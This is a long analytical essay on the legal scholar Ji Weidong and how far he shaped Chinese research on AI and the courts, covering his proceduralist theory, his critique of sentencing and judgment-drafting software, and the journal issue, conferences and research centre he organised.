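# Ji Weidong's influence on AI and law scholarship in China

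## Ji Weidong's career and institutions before he wrote on AI

Ji Weidong (季卫东, born 1957) is a Chinese legal scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. His field is the sociology of law, the study of how law works in society. He was dean of the university's KoGuan Law School (凯原法学院) from 2008 to 2018. Since then he has become a prominent organiser of Chinese research on artificial intelligence and law. He directs a research centre on the subject, edits books about it and chairs the computational law branch of the China Computer Federation.

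The list of posts makes Ji's influence on Chinese scholarship look easier to establish than it is. Holding an office, organising other people's work, being cited and changing minds are different things, and evidence of one is often weak evidence of the next. Someone can hold a post and do little with it, or be cited by people who would have written the same article anyway.

### Beijing, Kyoto, Kobe, Shanghai

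Ji earned his first law degree at Peking University in 1983 and then left for Japan, where he earned a master's degree (1987) and a doctorate (1993) at Kyoto University. His official profile, Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *季卫东*, gives these dates. A biography from about 2013, Coursera's *JI Weidong 季 卫东*, lists him as an associate professor at Kobe University from 1990, three years before his doctorate, and a full professor from 1996. It also lists a year as a visiting scholar at Stanford Law School in 1991–92. In 2008 he resigned from Kobe and went to Shanghai as dean.

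Ji spent about eighteen years on the staff of a Japanese university. His 1999 book in Japanese, whose title translates as *A Hypermodern Law*, won the first prize that the Japanese Association of Sociology of Law gave for an outstanding book. He also kept publishing for readers in China. Coursera lists six papers between 1987 and 2002 in *Social Sciences in China* (中国社会科学), one of the country's most prestigious journals, including one in its English edition. The earliest was about the uses and limits of systems theory in legal research.

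Much of Ji's work in these years was about who gets to choose, and within what limits. In *社会变迁与法制*, an article on social change and the legal system, Ji (1993) described China as caught in a cycle of handing power down and pulling it back, and looked for a "legal channel" that could connect the choices of individuals with the choice of institutions. In *Space of Choice and Judicial Discretion in China*, a discussion paper for a research centre at Kobe, Ji (2004) discussed the freedom of Chinese judges to decide cases as they see fit. The essay that matters most for his later writing on AI is also about choice.

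### The 1993 essay on procedure

Ji's essay *The Significance of Legal Procedures* (法律程序的意义) appeared in the first 1993 issue of *Social Sciences in China*. It sets out proceduralism, the view that a decision's legitimacy rests largely on fair procedure, including the chance to contest the decision.

Suppose a court orders a tenant to pay for a damaged flat. One way to defend the order is to show that it is correct under the statute. A proceduralist asks instead whether both sides spoke, whether the judge had a stake in the result, and whether the loser could appeal. People who will never agree on the correct answer may still accept an order that a court reached through a fair procedure.

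Ten years later, Qin Tiezheng (2003), in *法學家的現實挑戰*, explained how Ji thought this would work in China. Procedure screens out the differences of rank that the parties bring from outside the courtroom and gives each of them a formally equal chance to take part. Because the result depends on their exchange, nobody knows it at the start, so even the weaker party has a reason to participate. Ji called this the "cocoon effect", after the silkworm that binds itself in its own thread. On Qin's reading, procedure could also turn a political deadlock under an authoritarian government into a legal question without a direct clash with those in power. An obvious weakness is that those in power have to let the procedure run.

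The remark about computers is an aside in this argument. Ji later translated it in *The Change of Judicial Power in China in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Ji, 2021), an article on AI and the courts. He had written that China's imperial criminal codes fixed punishments so tightly that they left almost no range for sentencing. He thought it a pity that nobody had yet invented the computer, because China's ancestors might otherwise have designed an expert system (a program that applies hand-written rules to the facts a user enters) to sentence automatically. He wrote that China had gone further than the West to prevent arbitrary judgments, but said of this strictness that "Its motives may be understandable, but its effects are terrible".

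A lawmaker can stop a judge from acting on a whim in two ways. One is to fix the answer in advance, leaving the judge nothing to decide. The other is to leave the judge a choice but require a hearing of both sides, stated reasons and a chance to appeal. The imperial codes took the first way, and according to Ji they suppressed judges' choice along with their whims. He values procedure because it restrains those whims while still leaving judges a choice.

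In 2006 the Zichuan District Court in Shandong province began to use a computer system to work out criminal sentences, and other local courts followed. The Zichuan court's president, Wang Jiandong, defended the system on the ground that judges in a rural, mountainous area were generally of low professional quality and often abused their discretion, which is close to the old motive for rigid codes. Ji conceded a good deal to this argument and thought that such software could help judges search the law and avoid omissions. But he objected at the time, much as he had argued in 1993, that although the program can largely exclude arbitrariness, it also excludes the weighing of interests and policy that a good sentence needs.

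Ji also makes the larger claim that computer sentencing caught on easily in China because it suited a habit of thought inherited from the imperial codes. He does not test this claim. He also offers a more mundane cause, public anger at corrupt and inconsistent judgments, which would explain most of the easy acceptance on its own.

Ji himself connects his 1993 essay to the present, but one joke in a long essay is not a forecast. He did write on related subjects between that essay and his AI articles. The references in Ji's article include his 2001 paper on information technology in China's judicial reform, published in the journal of the Japanese association, a 2006 piece on computer sentencing for the newspaper *Southern Weekly*, and a 2007 law-journal article on the same subject. He had also been working on what he calls legal argumentation (法律议论), the exchange of reasons between parties,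 lawyers and judges that justifies a legal decision. A footnote in his 2019 article *人工智能时代的法律议论* traces that work back to papers of 1998 and 2015. When he turned to AI in 2018, he already had a theory of what courts are for and had used it to argue against computer sentencing.

### Chinese work on computers and law before 2017

Others started this field in China, and Ji's own short history of it, in the 2021 article, begins with "The Computerization of Legal Work," a 1983 paper by Gong Xiangrui and Li Keqiang, the future premier. Ji recalls that in 1985 postgraduates in Peking University's law department began using very simple equipment to build a system for looking up law on foreign-related matters. It grew into one of the best-known Chinese legal databases.

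Sentencing software has almost as long a history. In 1986 the national social science programme approved a project by the Shanghai scholars Zhu Huarong and Xiao Kaiquan on balancing sentences and on an expert system to help calculate them. In 1993, the same year Ji joked about automatic sentencing software, Zhao Tingguang of Wuhan University led the development of a working criminal-law system. It could retrieve legal information, help classify an offence, assist with the sentence, and reason about a case. According to Ji, more than 100 courts, procuratorates (the state prosecution offices) and law firms adopted it.

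The courts then began adopting computer systems on their own initiative. The Supreme People's Court included computer networks and online trial systems in its first five-year reform plan in 1999. Shanghai's No. 2 Intermediate Court had a case-handling aid with 35 subsystems in 2012, and at the end of 2016 Beijing's High Court launched a system that the press called a "robot judge". By 2017 the "smart court" (智慧法院), which brings digital records, data analysis and AI into court work, was a national programme. Ji came to the subject with a critique when development of these systems was already well under way, so his influence does not include introducing computers to Chinese lawyers.

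### What a dean and a supervisor can do

Ji was a law dean for ten years. A law dean in China shares the running of the school with a Party secretary and answers to the university, but has a large say in whom the school hires, which research centres it opens and which foreign partners it seeks. According to Coursera, Ji was also a vice-chairman of the Ministry of Education's guiding committee on legal education from 2013, a role that gave him a say in law teaching beyond his own school.

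Ji's deanship ended in 2018, the year his articles on AI began to appear. He may have gained colleagues, contacts and a reputation for building institutions as dean, but he was no longer leading the law school when Chinese legal scholars took up AI in large numbers.

A doctoral supervisor influences fewer people, but perhaps for longer. In China supervising doctorates is a recognised status, and the 1993 article in *Sociological Studies* already described Ji as a doctoral supervisor at Kobe. Supervisors help choose their students, steer their topics and can bring them into funded projects and editorial work. Some of those students later become supervisors themselves. But this influence is hard to judge from outside, since a student who writes a thesis on algorithms in 2020 may have got the idea from the supervisor or from the news.

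### The journal and the institute

As editor of the *Asian Journal of Law and Society*, Ji can influence what readers in his field see, most of all by choosing themes for special issues and inviting contributors. A trade notice, Research Information's *Asian Journal of Law and Society* (2013), announced the journal in September 2013 as a peer-reviewed, twice-yearly joint publication of Cambridge University Press and KoGuan Law School. The first issue is dated May 2014.

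Shanghai Jiao Tong University fairly calls Ji the journal's founder and editor-in-chief, but he was never the only one in charge. The front matter of the first issue of the Asian Journal of Law and Society (2014) lists five editors-in-chief: Ji, Setsuo Miyazawa of Aoyama Gakuin University, David Engel of the State University of New York, Tom Ginsburg of Chicago and Jan Michiel Otto of Leiden. Ji shared academic authority with these scholars abroad, but the daily work and the junior posts stayed at his own university, where the managing editor and his four assistants all worked.

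Ji explained the journal's purpose in its opening editorial, *Foreword* (2014), which went online that March. He wrote that it was the first English-language law and society journal edited in Asia, and he wanted Asian scholars to have a platform of their own. He set three guidelines. Its method would be to explain social phenomena through law and interpret legal order within society. Its values would start from relationships between people (*guanxi*), whereas conventional legal scholarship starts from the individual. Its main theme would be the interplay of formal and informal rules. Ji's proceduralism also appears in the foreword, where he rests the rule of law on "procedural recognition and participation by the public". The plan did not include artificial intelligence. The first issue covered topics from land law in Cambodia to law firms in Japan, and the journal's AI issue came years later.

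The second institution is the China Institute for Socio-Legal Studies, which studies law with the methods of social science. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Research Centers* places it within the law school. Its beginnings are less clear than the journal's. The author biography on the bookseller Abbey's page for *Towards the Rule of Law in China* lists Ji as the institute's president since 2018, but the institute may be older than his presidency. According to Coursera, he had directed a Law and Society Center at the university since 2009. The institute may have grown out of that center, though this is a guess based on the names.

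After Ji left the deanship, he still had the research institute to lead. In 2020, the institute became one of the two parent institutions of the university's Center for Artificial Intelligence Governance and Law.

In July 2016, after the journal and before the institute, Shanghai Jiao Tong University hosted the first of what was meant to be an annual conference on the sociology of law in China. The university called it "an epoch-making move" that would presumably help the field to win "an independent disciplinary status". The university was praising its own event, but the statement shows that Ji and his colleagues wanted recognition for the sociology of law in 2016, and that AI was not part of that aim.

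### The 2017 national project

Project 17ZDA130, "Research on Big Data and the Modernisation of the Trial System and Trial Capability" (大数据与审判体系和审判能力现代化研究), is the clearest example of what holding a post can do and how little it proves. It is a major project of the National Social Science Fund, the state's main fund for humanities and social science research.

In July 2017, the planning office that runs the fund issued its call for bids, *2017年度国家社会科学基金重大项目招标公告* (2017). It listed 369 topics, with in principle one winner for each. A winner would usually get 800,000 yuan, roughly 120,000 US dollars at the time, for about five years' work. Universities had to bid as institutions, and each team had one chief expert. That person needed a full professor's rank or a senior official post and could not already be running another major national project. The chief expert could divide the work into up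 to five sub-projects, each led by a scholar of at least associate professor's rank.

The funding for such a project is modest, and its head benefits mainly from other people's work. Several established academics and their students commit to working on one question for years and publish under the project's number. Ji's 2019 article is a small example of this. He labels it an interim result of project 17ZDA130 and thanks five doctoral students by name, four for comments on the draft and one for gathering references and checking the argument from a computer scientist's point of view.

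A Major Project award also brings prestige, to the university as much as to the professor. After the 2017 results, Sun Yat-sen University announced in *10 SYSU projects approved as Major Projects of the National Social Science* that its ten awards placed it third in the country.

But Ji could not freely choose his project's topic. The planning office rejected topics that bidders had devised themselves, and his project's title is identical to number 128 on its 2017 list, *2017年度国家社科基金重大项目招标选题研究方向*. The list does not include proposers' names, so someone in Shanghai may have suggested the topic beforehand. The wording was the courts' own. That October, Cui (2017), the president of Shanghai's High Court, used the same phrase about modernising the trial system and trial capability in *“Artificial Intelligence” Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative* to describe what AI was doing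 for his judges.

The award is good evidence that the reviewers thought Ji's team was the right one for the project. The state had already put big data and the courts on the agenda, so the award does little to show that Ji put them there. He could still choose what to say under an official title, and he used that freedom to warn judges against relying on the technology.

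## His articles on AI and law since 2018 and who cites them

Ji published his warning to judges in the first 2018 issue of the law journal *东方法学* (Oriental Law). The English version, which also contains his short history of computers in Chinese courts, went online in February 2021. He has written about AI several times since, but this article contains most of his case against letting software decide cases.

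### When software drafts the judgment

In June 2017 the Communist Party's commission for political and legal affairs sent more than a dozen scholars to Shanghai, Nanjing and Guiyang to look at pilot court reforms. Ji writes that local attention had by then shifted from new institutions to new technology, including robot lawyers and "data cages" to limit judges' discretion.

Caseloads were growing at double-digit rates every year. As with sentencing software, Ji accepts computers that only save judges work, but he objects to software that writes the judgment or uses big data to "correct" judges who depart from the usual result.

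Ji's argument starts from the reasons people accept a judge's decision as final. Nobody may interfere with judges, their jobs are secure, and they have the final say in disputes. Ji thinks these unusual privileges are legitimate only because courts select judges strictly, hold trials in the open, test every claim against opposing argument, and usually allow an appeal.

If a program drafts the judgment in a loan dispute, the judge still signs it, but the software company has made part of the decision, because someone there chose which past cases the program learns from and which facts it looks for. The company's engineers were not selected as judges and never heard the parties. It also becomes less clear who is responsible, since a judge who gets the case wrong can blame the program.

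Ji predicts that judges will sooner or later rely on whatever draft the program gives them, even though they have to check it, because they have too many cases, fixed deadlines and the usual human inertia. He calls the result "algorithmic dictatorship". Much of his argument depends on this prediction, which is a reasonable guess, though he has no figures on how often judges change a draft.

If the draft largely settles the case, there is little point in arguing in court. Ji says that AI could become the "guillotine" of court debate, and that appeals would also lose much of their meaning. Software that learns from old judgments repeats their mistakes and prejudices, and makes it harder for courts to recognise new rights through new cases. People have also faked some of the data to meet performance targets.

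His remedy is mostly legal. China was revising its laws on court organisation and on judges, and Ji wanted them to state clearly who conducts a trial. He also wanted rules for the judicial assistants, data departments and outside contractors that already affect cases indirectly. He thought AI should remain an auxiliary tool.

Ji also argues that the US federal sentencing guidelines don't support the case for sentencing software in China. He says the American guidelines are closer to a manual on how to use discretion, with moral and policy aims written in, and are subject to constitutional review. Chinese statutes leave terms such as "reasonable" undefined, and local rules often contradict national ones. Somebody has to resolve these problems before a program can apply the law, and then update the program whenever the law changes.

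The article doesn't separate its claim about AI's ability from its claim about authority. Ji argues that AI cannot handle difficult facts, tangled relationships and emotions well enough to reach a fair and convincing judgment. This claim has grown weaker as the models have improved, and it was hard to reconcile from the start with his opening statement that AI will soon surpass human intelligence and "play the role of God". His claim about authority is much more convincing, because even a program that never made a mistake would leave the losing party without an accountable person who had listened to both sides. This claim applies Ji's old proceduralism to a new case, and the article would be stronger if it relied on that alone.

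### Making legal argument computable

In 2019 Ji wrote about a wider range of topics. He published an article on the ideas, law and policy of AI development in the fifth issue of *东方法学*, and another on how 5G networks would affect society and the rule of law. His most ambitious article that year, on legal argumentation, appeared in *法学研究* (Chinese Journal of Law) at the end of the year.

Ji begins by arguing that when courts adopt AI to keep judges' personal preferences out of decisions, they also limit what the parties can argue about, because the program fixes in advance which questions matter and which methods count. This may remove argument from the process along with the preferences. And because nobody can see inside the algorithm, it is as opaque to the parties as a judge's whim.

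Ji distinguishes argumentation from legal interpretation in the narrow sense. On the old textbook view, interpretation means applying a given rule to given facts to reach a conclusion, which is easy to program. In argumentation, the parties can dispute the rule itself or appeal to shared values, and a conclusion is justified once no objections remain. Ji complains that research on AI in the courts had dealt almost entirely with interpretation.

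Some of his reasons for doubting AI systems are now out of date. He says that legal dialogue systems reason poorly because they lack common sense, and that an image system can only report that a large grey animal is 92% likely to be an elephant and 8% likely to be a rhinoceros. Current models can handle everyday language and recognize elephants.

His proposal has aged better than his doubts. Ji wants lawyers to organise their own knowledge so that a computer can help with argument as well as with rules. This would take three things:

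- **A protocol for the exchange.** Each side makes recognised moves: it claims, concedes, denies, produces a rule, offers an argument, rebuts or withdraws. Ji takes the parts of an argument from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, and cites the computer scientist Thomas Gordon's model of pleading as a game.
- **A catalogue of topics.** A topic here is a stock point that lawyers argue from. Ji reprints a list of 64 by the German jurist Gerhard Struck, including "hear the other side", "doubt favours the accused" and "draw lots for what cannot be divided". He admits that the list is untidy and is itself a subjective hypothesis.
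- **Weights for the topics.** When two topics point in different directions, the system needs some way to rank them.

Estoppel, the rule that stops people from going back on a statement others have relied on, shows how the catalogue might work. Ji breaks it into smaller rules. Under one of them, estoppel applies if the relying party would lose more from the court allowing the change of position than the other party would lose from the court forbidding it. The longer the original statement stood, the stronger the case for protecting those who relied on it. A program can use rules like these, although somebody still has to estimate the losses.

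In 2018, Ji argued that software could not properly represent the higher-order rules that decide which norm takes priority. A year later, he proposed a way to represent them, asking lawyers to write them down. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, since he still wants experts to supervise the system and courts to leave room for open argument.

The weakest part of Ji's proposal is how it sets the weights of principles. One method he suggests is counting how often a principle appears in judgments, the mass media and online opinion. This is a strange suggestion from a proceduralist, because a week of public anger about a crime could raise the weight of deterrence just before the trial.

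### A network of six topics

Ji also suggests weighting a topic by its place in a network. In a small example, he takes six topics, here called A to F, and draws a line between any two that are connected in argument. The simplest score is the number of lines a topic has, and C has the highest, with four.

But a link to a well-connected topic might be worth more than a link to an isolated one, so Ji uses a method that the sociologist Phillip Bonacich devised for measuring status in social groups. Each topic's new score is the sum of its neighbours' scores. D is linked to C, E and F, which have four, three and two links, so D scores 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. C is linked to A, B, D and E, so it scores 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8. If R is a six-by-six table with a 1 wherever two topics are linked and a 0 elsewhere, and P₁ is the column of link counts, the new scores are P₂ = R × P₁.

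| Topic | Linked to | Number of links | Sum of neighbours' links | Score after many rounds (highest = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 1 | 4 | 0.37 |
| B | C | 1 | 4 | 0.37 |
| C | A, B, D, E | 4 | 8 | 1.00 |
| D | C, E, F | 3 | 9 | 1.00 |
| E | C, D, F | 3 | 9 | 1.00 |
| F | D, E | 2 | 6 | 0.73 |

After one round, D and E overtake C. Ji correctly says that the calculation should continue until the proportions settle, and when they do, C, D and E are tied. Readers can check this in the last column, where the scores of each topic's neighbours add up to about 2.73 times its own score. Ji's table gives C only 0.89, apparently by mistake. That is the result after one round (8 divided by 9), while his other five figures are final scores. His general point still holds, because the method does take account of the whole network, but in his example D and E catch up with C and do not overtake it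 in the end.

The larger problem is interpreting the score. A line shows only that two topics are related, not whether one supports or opposes the other, so C might be central because every other topic supports it or because every other topic is an objection to it. A high score also doesn't make a topic decisive. If F is the rule that nobody may judge their own case, and the judge owns shares in the defendant company, F settles the matter regardless of how D and E score.

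Someone also has to draw the links between topics, and Ji's six topics are invented. He cites a study by James Fowler and colleagues that ranked 26,681 US Supreme Court opinions from 1791 to 2005 using the actual citations among them, then checked the ranking against other indicators. But such a ranking measures how much later judges relied on a case, and judges can rely on a bad precedent for decades.

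### Citations and near neighbours

The natural measure of how often other scholars use Ji's AI articles is a citation count from CNKI, the main Chinese database of academic articles. No reliable count has turned up, nor has a confirmed example of a work that cites them, so the true figure is unknown and may be high. The *法学研究* web page for Ji's article on argumentation records 1,847 views of the abstract and 145 downloads of the full text, which suggests that people read the article, though readers often don't cite what they read.

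Among scholars who worked on the same questions, the closest match is Ma Changshan, whose 2020 article *司法人工智能的重塑效应及其限度* examines how AI reshapes the courts and where its limits lie. Ma published it in the same journal less than a year after Ji's piece on argumentation. It likewise concludes that AI should assist judges and leave the decision to them, but Ma does not cite Ji.

Ma is more hopeful than Ji about what technology can do for access to the courts, but puts Ji's worry about appeals more sharply. China has four levels of court. If all four use one algorithm, an appeal will produce the same answer as the trial. If each uses a different one, Ma asks who guarantees that the four are equally good. Ma also argues that justice has no fixed ranking of values and that nobody can model it by calculation. This is a direct objection to Ji's scheme of weights, though Ma may not have had it in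 mind. Both scholars cite Gordon's book on pleading, so some of the similarity between them may come from shared reading.

In *Is There Still Room for the Application of Legal Methodology*, Lei (2025) returns to the question for large language models, arguing that calculation is not reasoning, that judging means giving reasons, and that algorithms cannot replace creative interpretation. Ji would agree with nearly all of it, but the similarity is poor evidence of influence, because caution about AI judges was common in China from early on. The bibliography of *Smart courts, smart justice?* (Papagianneas 2024), a Leiden doctoral thesis, includes two other Chinese articles from 2018 on the problems or limits of AI in the courts, one of them in *东方法学* itself.

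The best available overview, Song and Zhao's *中国数字法学研究的奠基与深拓（2018-2023）* (2024), reviews six years of Chinese research on digital law. They report that scholars now take a conservative view of AI judging, accepting that it is feasible but insisting on limits. That is roughly Ji's position, but Song and Zhao credit it to others and do not mention him. They give no ranking or citation counts, and one review's footnotes are only a selection, but the omission also counts somewhat against the idea that Ji's articles are the standard reference in the field.

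### Was the field a bubble?

The fifth 2019 issue of *东方法学* carried both Ji's policy article and Liu Yanhong's *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判*. Liu (2019) accused Chinese research on AI and law of turning against common sense and producing an academic bubble. Liu does not name Ji, and was working on a national project with the same title as Ji's.

Liu complains that scholars label anything automatic as AI. One article treated thefts from cash machines as a problem of the AI era, though China had had cash machines since 1987. Others started from the case of an industrial robot that killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant, which Liu regards as an ordinary factory accident. Liu also thinks many of the problems are fake, such as what rights to give Sophia, the talking robot that received Saudi citizenship in 2017, or how to punish a robot that cannot feel pain. Finally, Liu objects that scholars were offering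 policy advice when they should have been working through existing legal doctrine.

Most of this criticism does not apply to Ji. His articles on the courts deal with systems that judges were already using, and he asks who is responsible for their results, which is a real legal question. Liu shares Ji's fear that developers will write their own biases and commercial interests into court software. The criticism does apply to Ji's talk of machines playing God, which Liu could have used as an example.

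Liu holds that AI has not challenged the basic theory of law and that lawyers only have to apply what they know to new situations, whereas Ji thinks that careless use of AI could bring down the design of the modern court. Ji's best evidence is the software company that helps decide cases, since the old rules on judges' duties are based on judges making the decision. But Liu could reply that under those rules the judge is still responsible, because the judge makes the decision.

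In *热与冷* ("Hot and Cold"), Zuo Weimin (2019) contrasts enthusiastic talk about legal AI with its weak use in Chinese courts. A CNKI search for "law" and "artificial intelligence" found at most 15 publications a year before 2016, then 62 in 2016 and 288 in 2017, so the boom was well under way when Ji's first AI article came out. Judges in one city said that their system for finding similar cases returned poor matches, drew mainly on provinces such as Henan and Shandong, and was missing whole years. Many used commercial search tools instead. Some judges in Jiangsu said that they did not use their province's much-praised system at all.

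Zuo doesn't name Ji either. But if judges ignore the software, they are not about to defer to it, and Ji's "algorithmic dictatorship" looks a long way off. Ji too complained about poor court data, and in 2019 he wrote that legal AI was still far from its goals and fit only for simple, separate tasks. He was warning about what happens once the tools are good enough to save a busy judge time. Zuo's findings therefore don't refute him, though they suggest that in 2019 bad software was the more pressing problem.

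They also disagree about what to do next. Zuo wants law schools to hire statisticians and computer scientists to build better legal AI. He complains that Chinese legal scholars discuss how to regulate AI without learning how it works. Ji's six-topic network at least tries to engage with the mathematics, but it contains no actual cases, and Zuo mainly wants evidence.

### From court software to AI agents

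In June 2026 Ji published an article on the news site Caixin calling for legislation specifically about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. He wants the legislation to contain their risks while the technology changes quickly. He describes an ordinary chatbot as an adviser that only talks, whereas an agent has "hands and feet" and can remember, pick its own tools, check its results and learn from its mistakes. He considers this a leap from passive tool to acting subject.

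Ji worries more about groups of agents than single ones. He argues that when many agents divide up a task and respond to each other, they produce effects that nobody can predict by studying each agent separately, which makes them much harder to govern. He had already written in the 2019 article on argumentation that connected AI systems would become harder to predict and control as they reacted to one another.

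In 2018, Ji's answer was to keep AI in an auxiliary role. That is harder to apply to agents, because people use them to act without step-by-step instructions. Agents also already exist, unlike the imaginary machines that Liu had mocked scholars for legislating about. Two weeks before Ji's article, engineers in Hangzhou were installing an open-source agent called OpenClaw for members of the public for free. But Liu also argued that rules for the people who build and use AI would be enough. That argument still applies, and anyone who wants a special law for agents has to explain what those rules would miss.

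## The conferences, journal issue, books and research bodies he organised

Ji began organising other people's research on AI in 2018, the year of his first article on the subject. He wanted to hold a symposium on big data, AI and the courts the following June in Oñati, a small Spanish town with an international institute for the sociology of law. Ji recalls in *Editorial* (2020) that four Chinese scholars liked the idea, including his colleague Cheng Jinhua and Zuo Weimin of Sichuan University, who soon reported that Chinese judges made little use of legal AI.

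On 19 November Ji emailed Håkan Hydén, an emeritus professor of the sociology of law at Lund University in Sweden, and asked him to co-chair a call for papers. Hydén was already interested in algorithms as a kind of social norm. He agreed, and a month later sent Ji abstracts from several younger researchers who planned to come with him.

### Oñati and Osaka

The two sessions took place in June 2019, during a joint meeting of the Oñati institute and the international Research Committee on Sociology of Law. Ji had planned an exchange between Europe and Asia. All the Europeans came, but most of the Chinese speakers could not because of visas and other problems. Some sent papers later. Ji gives Hydén's team much of the credit for making the sessions work.

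In Oñati, Ji also reconnected with Shozo Ota, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, and told him about his plan for a special issue of the Asian Journal of Law and Society. Ota put him in touch with two Japanese researchers on legal AI, Katsumi Nitta and Ken Satoh. For the Asian Law and Society Association's meeting in Osaka that December, Ota later proposed a joint session on how AI can help judges, lawyers and litigants. Ji went with Cheng and another colleague, Yang Li. The Japanese speakers, Ota and the information scientist Yoshinobu Kano, described training computer programs on judicial examination questions and statutes to uncover the structure of legal reasoning.

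The Japanese group had already come together without Ji. On 7 June 2019 Ota presented a national survey, *People's Expectation and Attitude toward AI-assisted Courts* (2019), in a conference session that Satoh and Nitta ran. Japanese work on legal expert systems goes back to a national computer project of 1982, and the country has had a regular workshop on law and computing since 2007. Ji's contribution was to connect his Shanghai colleagues with people who had worked in the field for decades. The connection was useful to the Shanghai side and depended a good deal on a chance meeting with Ota.

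### The special issue

The Asian Journal of Law and Society published the results as "Law and Artificial Intelligence in Asia", its third issue of 2020. Ji writes that he and his colleagues selected eight papers, but he describes nine. The contents page also lists nine, plus his editorial. He may have left his own paper out of the count.

Four of the nine papers came from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They were Ji's own article on judicial power, Jin and He's *An Artificial-Intelligence-Based Semantic Assist Framework for Judicial Trials* (2020), Zheng's *China's Grand Design of People's Smart Courts* (2020), and Yang, Yi and Peng's *Big-Data Measurement-Model Research about Judges' Actual Workload in China* (2020). The last was written jointly with the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, where Peng works. The only Chinese paper from outside Shanghai was Zuo and Wang's *Judicial Big Data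 and Big-Data-Based Legal Research in China* (2020), and the only Japanese paper was Nitta and Satoh's *AI Applications to the Law Domain in Japan* (2020).

| Authors | Where they worked, or how they joined | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Hydén | Lund University, co-chair of the call | Algorithms as a new kind of norm |
| Larsson | Joined through Hydén | Europe's ethics guidelines for AI |
| Fortes | Joined through Hydén | Robot judges and due process |
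| Nitta and Satoh | National Institute of Informatics, Japan | Legal AI in Japan |
| Zuo and Wang | Sichuan University | Court data and research based on it |
| Ji | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | AI and judicial power |
| Jin and He | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Software to assist trials |
| Yang and colleagues | Shanghai Jiao Tong University (two of three) | Measuring judges' workload |
| Zheng | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | The smart court programme |

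"Asia" in the title means China and Japan. Ji regretted finding nobody suitable to write about Singapore, which had done much to digitise its courts, or about South Korea.

Several of the papers deal with Ji's own concerns. Hydén points out that algorithms govern people's daily lives, but people cannot change them through democratic procedures. He favours trial and error because nobody can fully predict what such systems will do, and he likes the special zones where Japan tests AI. Ji says Japan took the idea for these zones from China's special economic zones. Stefan Larsson compares European rules for AI with Chinese and Japanese ones. Pedro Fortes discusses COMPAS, an American program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, and argues that courts should use procedural justice to constrain such programs. His argument is close to Ji's position, though Fortes came to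 the project through Hydén.

Jin and He, who are engineers, accept part of Ji's objection to court software. They admit that applying such tools directly in trials is controversial because the logic of their output is irregular, and they try to build a system that can explain its results. If the system works, it would help a judge check a draft, but it would not resolve Ji's complaint that the people who wrote the program have no authority to decide the case.

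The clearest gain for the Chinese authors was an outlet in English. *Smart Courts and the Push for Technological Innovation in China's Judicial System*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites Zheng's paper to explain what Chinese courts can do with big data. The think tank's readers would be unlikely to find the same argument in a Chinese law journal. Zuo and Wang could also warn foreign researchers that China's online collections of judgments contain flawed data.

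But four of the five Chinese papers came from the editor's university. Both of the journal's managing editors also worked there, and its editorial board included Hydén, Ota and Cheng. There are innocent reasons for this, since editors often begin a new subject with people they know, and Shanghai Jiao Tong University already had lawyers and engineers working together. Nitta and Satoh also thank an anonymous reviewer for detailed suggestions, so there was some outside checking. Even so, the issue is much better evidence that Ji could organise his colleagues than that scholars elsewhere in China followed him. Of the two Chinese authors from outside Shanghai, at least Zuo was already an established researcher in the field and hardly needed Ji to interest him in it.

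The Asian Journal of Law and Society's *AJLS Special Themes* lists eleven later themes up to the end of 2023, from monarchy to refugees in Indonesia, and none is about AI.

The annual Chinese conference on the sociology of law started in Shanghai in 2016 with no stated interest in AI, and it took longer to reach the subject. Its ninth meeting, held at Beihang University in Beijing in November 2024, had the digital age as its theme and a separate session on digital law. Nanchang University's law school, which sent a speaker, reported more than 80 participants and seven organising bodies. Ji leads three of them: his institute, the Shanghai Law Society's sociology of law branch and the journal. He was well placed to suggest the theme, but ChatGPT had been out for two years and the other organisers could easily have thought of it themselves.

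### The Center for AI Governance and Law

On 10 July 2020, Shanghai Jiao Tong University unveiled its Center for Artificial Intelligence Governance and Law at the rule of law forum of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. The center's parent institutions were the university's Artificial Intelligence Institute and Ji's China Institute for Socio-Legal Studies. The university's president gave Ji his letter of appointment as director at the ceremony.

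The centre has five research directions:

- AI governance
- legal AI
- legal uses of big data
- network and data security
- rules and institutions for governing data

The university named four core members besides Ji: Cheng, deputy dean of the law school and Ji's deputy at the institute; Zheng Ge, a law professor; Jin Yaohui, chief engineer of the Artificial Intelligence Institute; and He Yuan, an associate professor of law. Ji, Zheng and Jin had papers in the special issue, and Cheng had gone to Osaka, so the centre formalised an existing group.

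The members described the centre's purpose differently. Zheng divided the work into the "law of algorithms", meaning rules on matters such as transparency and data protection, and the "algorithm of law", meaning the use of AI to express legal rules. Cheng hoped for a revolution in legal research that would use scientific methods to close the gap between legal norms and facts. Jin had the more modest and probably more achievable hope that AI students would learn what lawyers need and law students would learn more about AI. Ji wanted the centre to produce "a Chinese plan" for governing AI.

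Shanghai Jiao Tong University also claimed that the centre was the first Chinese institution to specialise in AI governance and the legal questions around it. This is wrong on any ordinary reading. Tsinghua University had launched an Institute for Studies on Artificial Intelligence and Law on 15 December 2018, almost nineteen months earlier, according to its *2018 Computational Law Forum in Tsinghua Law School* (2018). Even if "governance" covers ethics, policy and technical standards as well as law, the Tsinghua institute had helped to organise a forum in September 2019 with a panel on AI governance and the legal rules for it, according to Tsinghua University's *The 2nd International Computational Law Forum at Tsinghua Law School* (2019).

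Ji's colleagues had good reason to know about the older institute. At that forum, six law schools, including KoGuan, launched an alliance for computational law (计算法学), which applies computing and data analysis to law and studies the legal problems computing raises. *Professor Liu Yanhong was invited to participate in the inauguration ceremony* (Southeast University, 2019) lists Cheng as KoGuan's representative at the alliance's first working meeting, ten months before he stood beside Ji at the unveiling. Another member, Southwest University of Political Science and Law, already had a school of AI and law. Liu Yanhong, who called Chinese research on AI and law a bubble that same year, spoke in support of the alliance on behalf of Southeast University.

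### Lawyers among computer scientists

Ji's university profile lists him as chairman of the computational law branch of the China Computer Federation (CCF), a national society of computer scientists, but doesn't say when he took the post. In 2021 the federation's executive board decided to set up the branch and asked for founding members. CCF (2021), in *First Executive Members of CCF Computational Law Branch Announced*, reported that the preparatory team had chosen 109, who would elect the branch's leaders at a founding meeting on 29 October.

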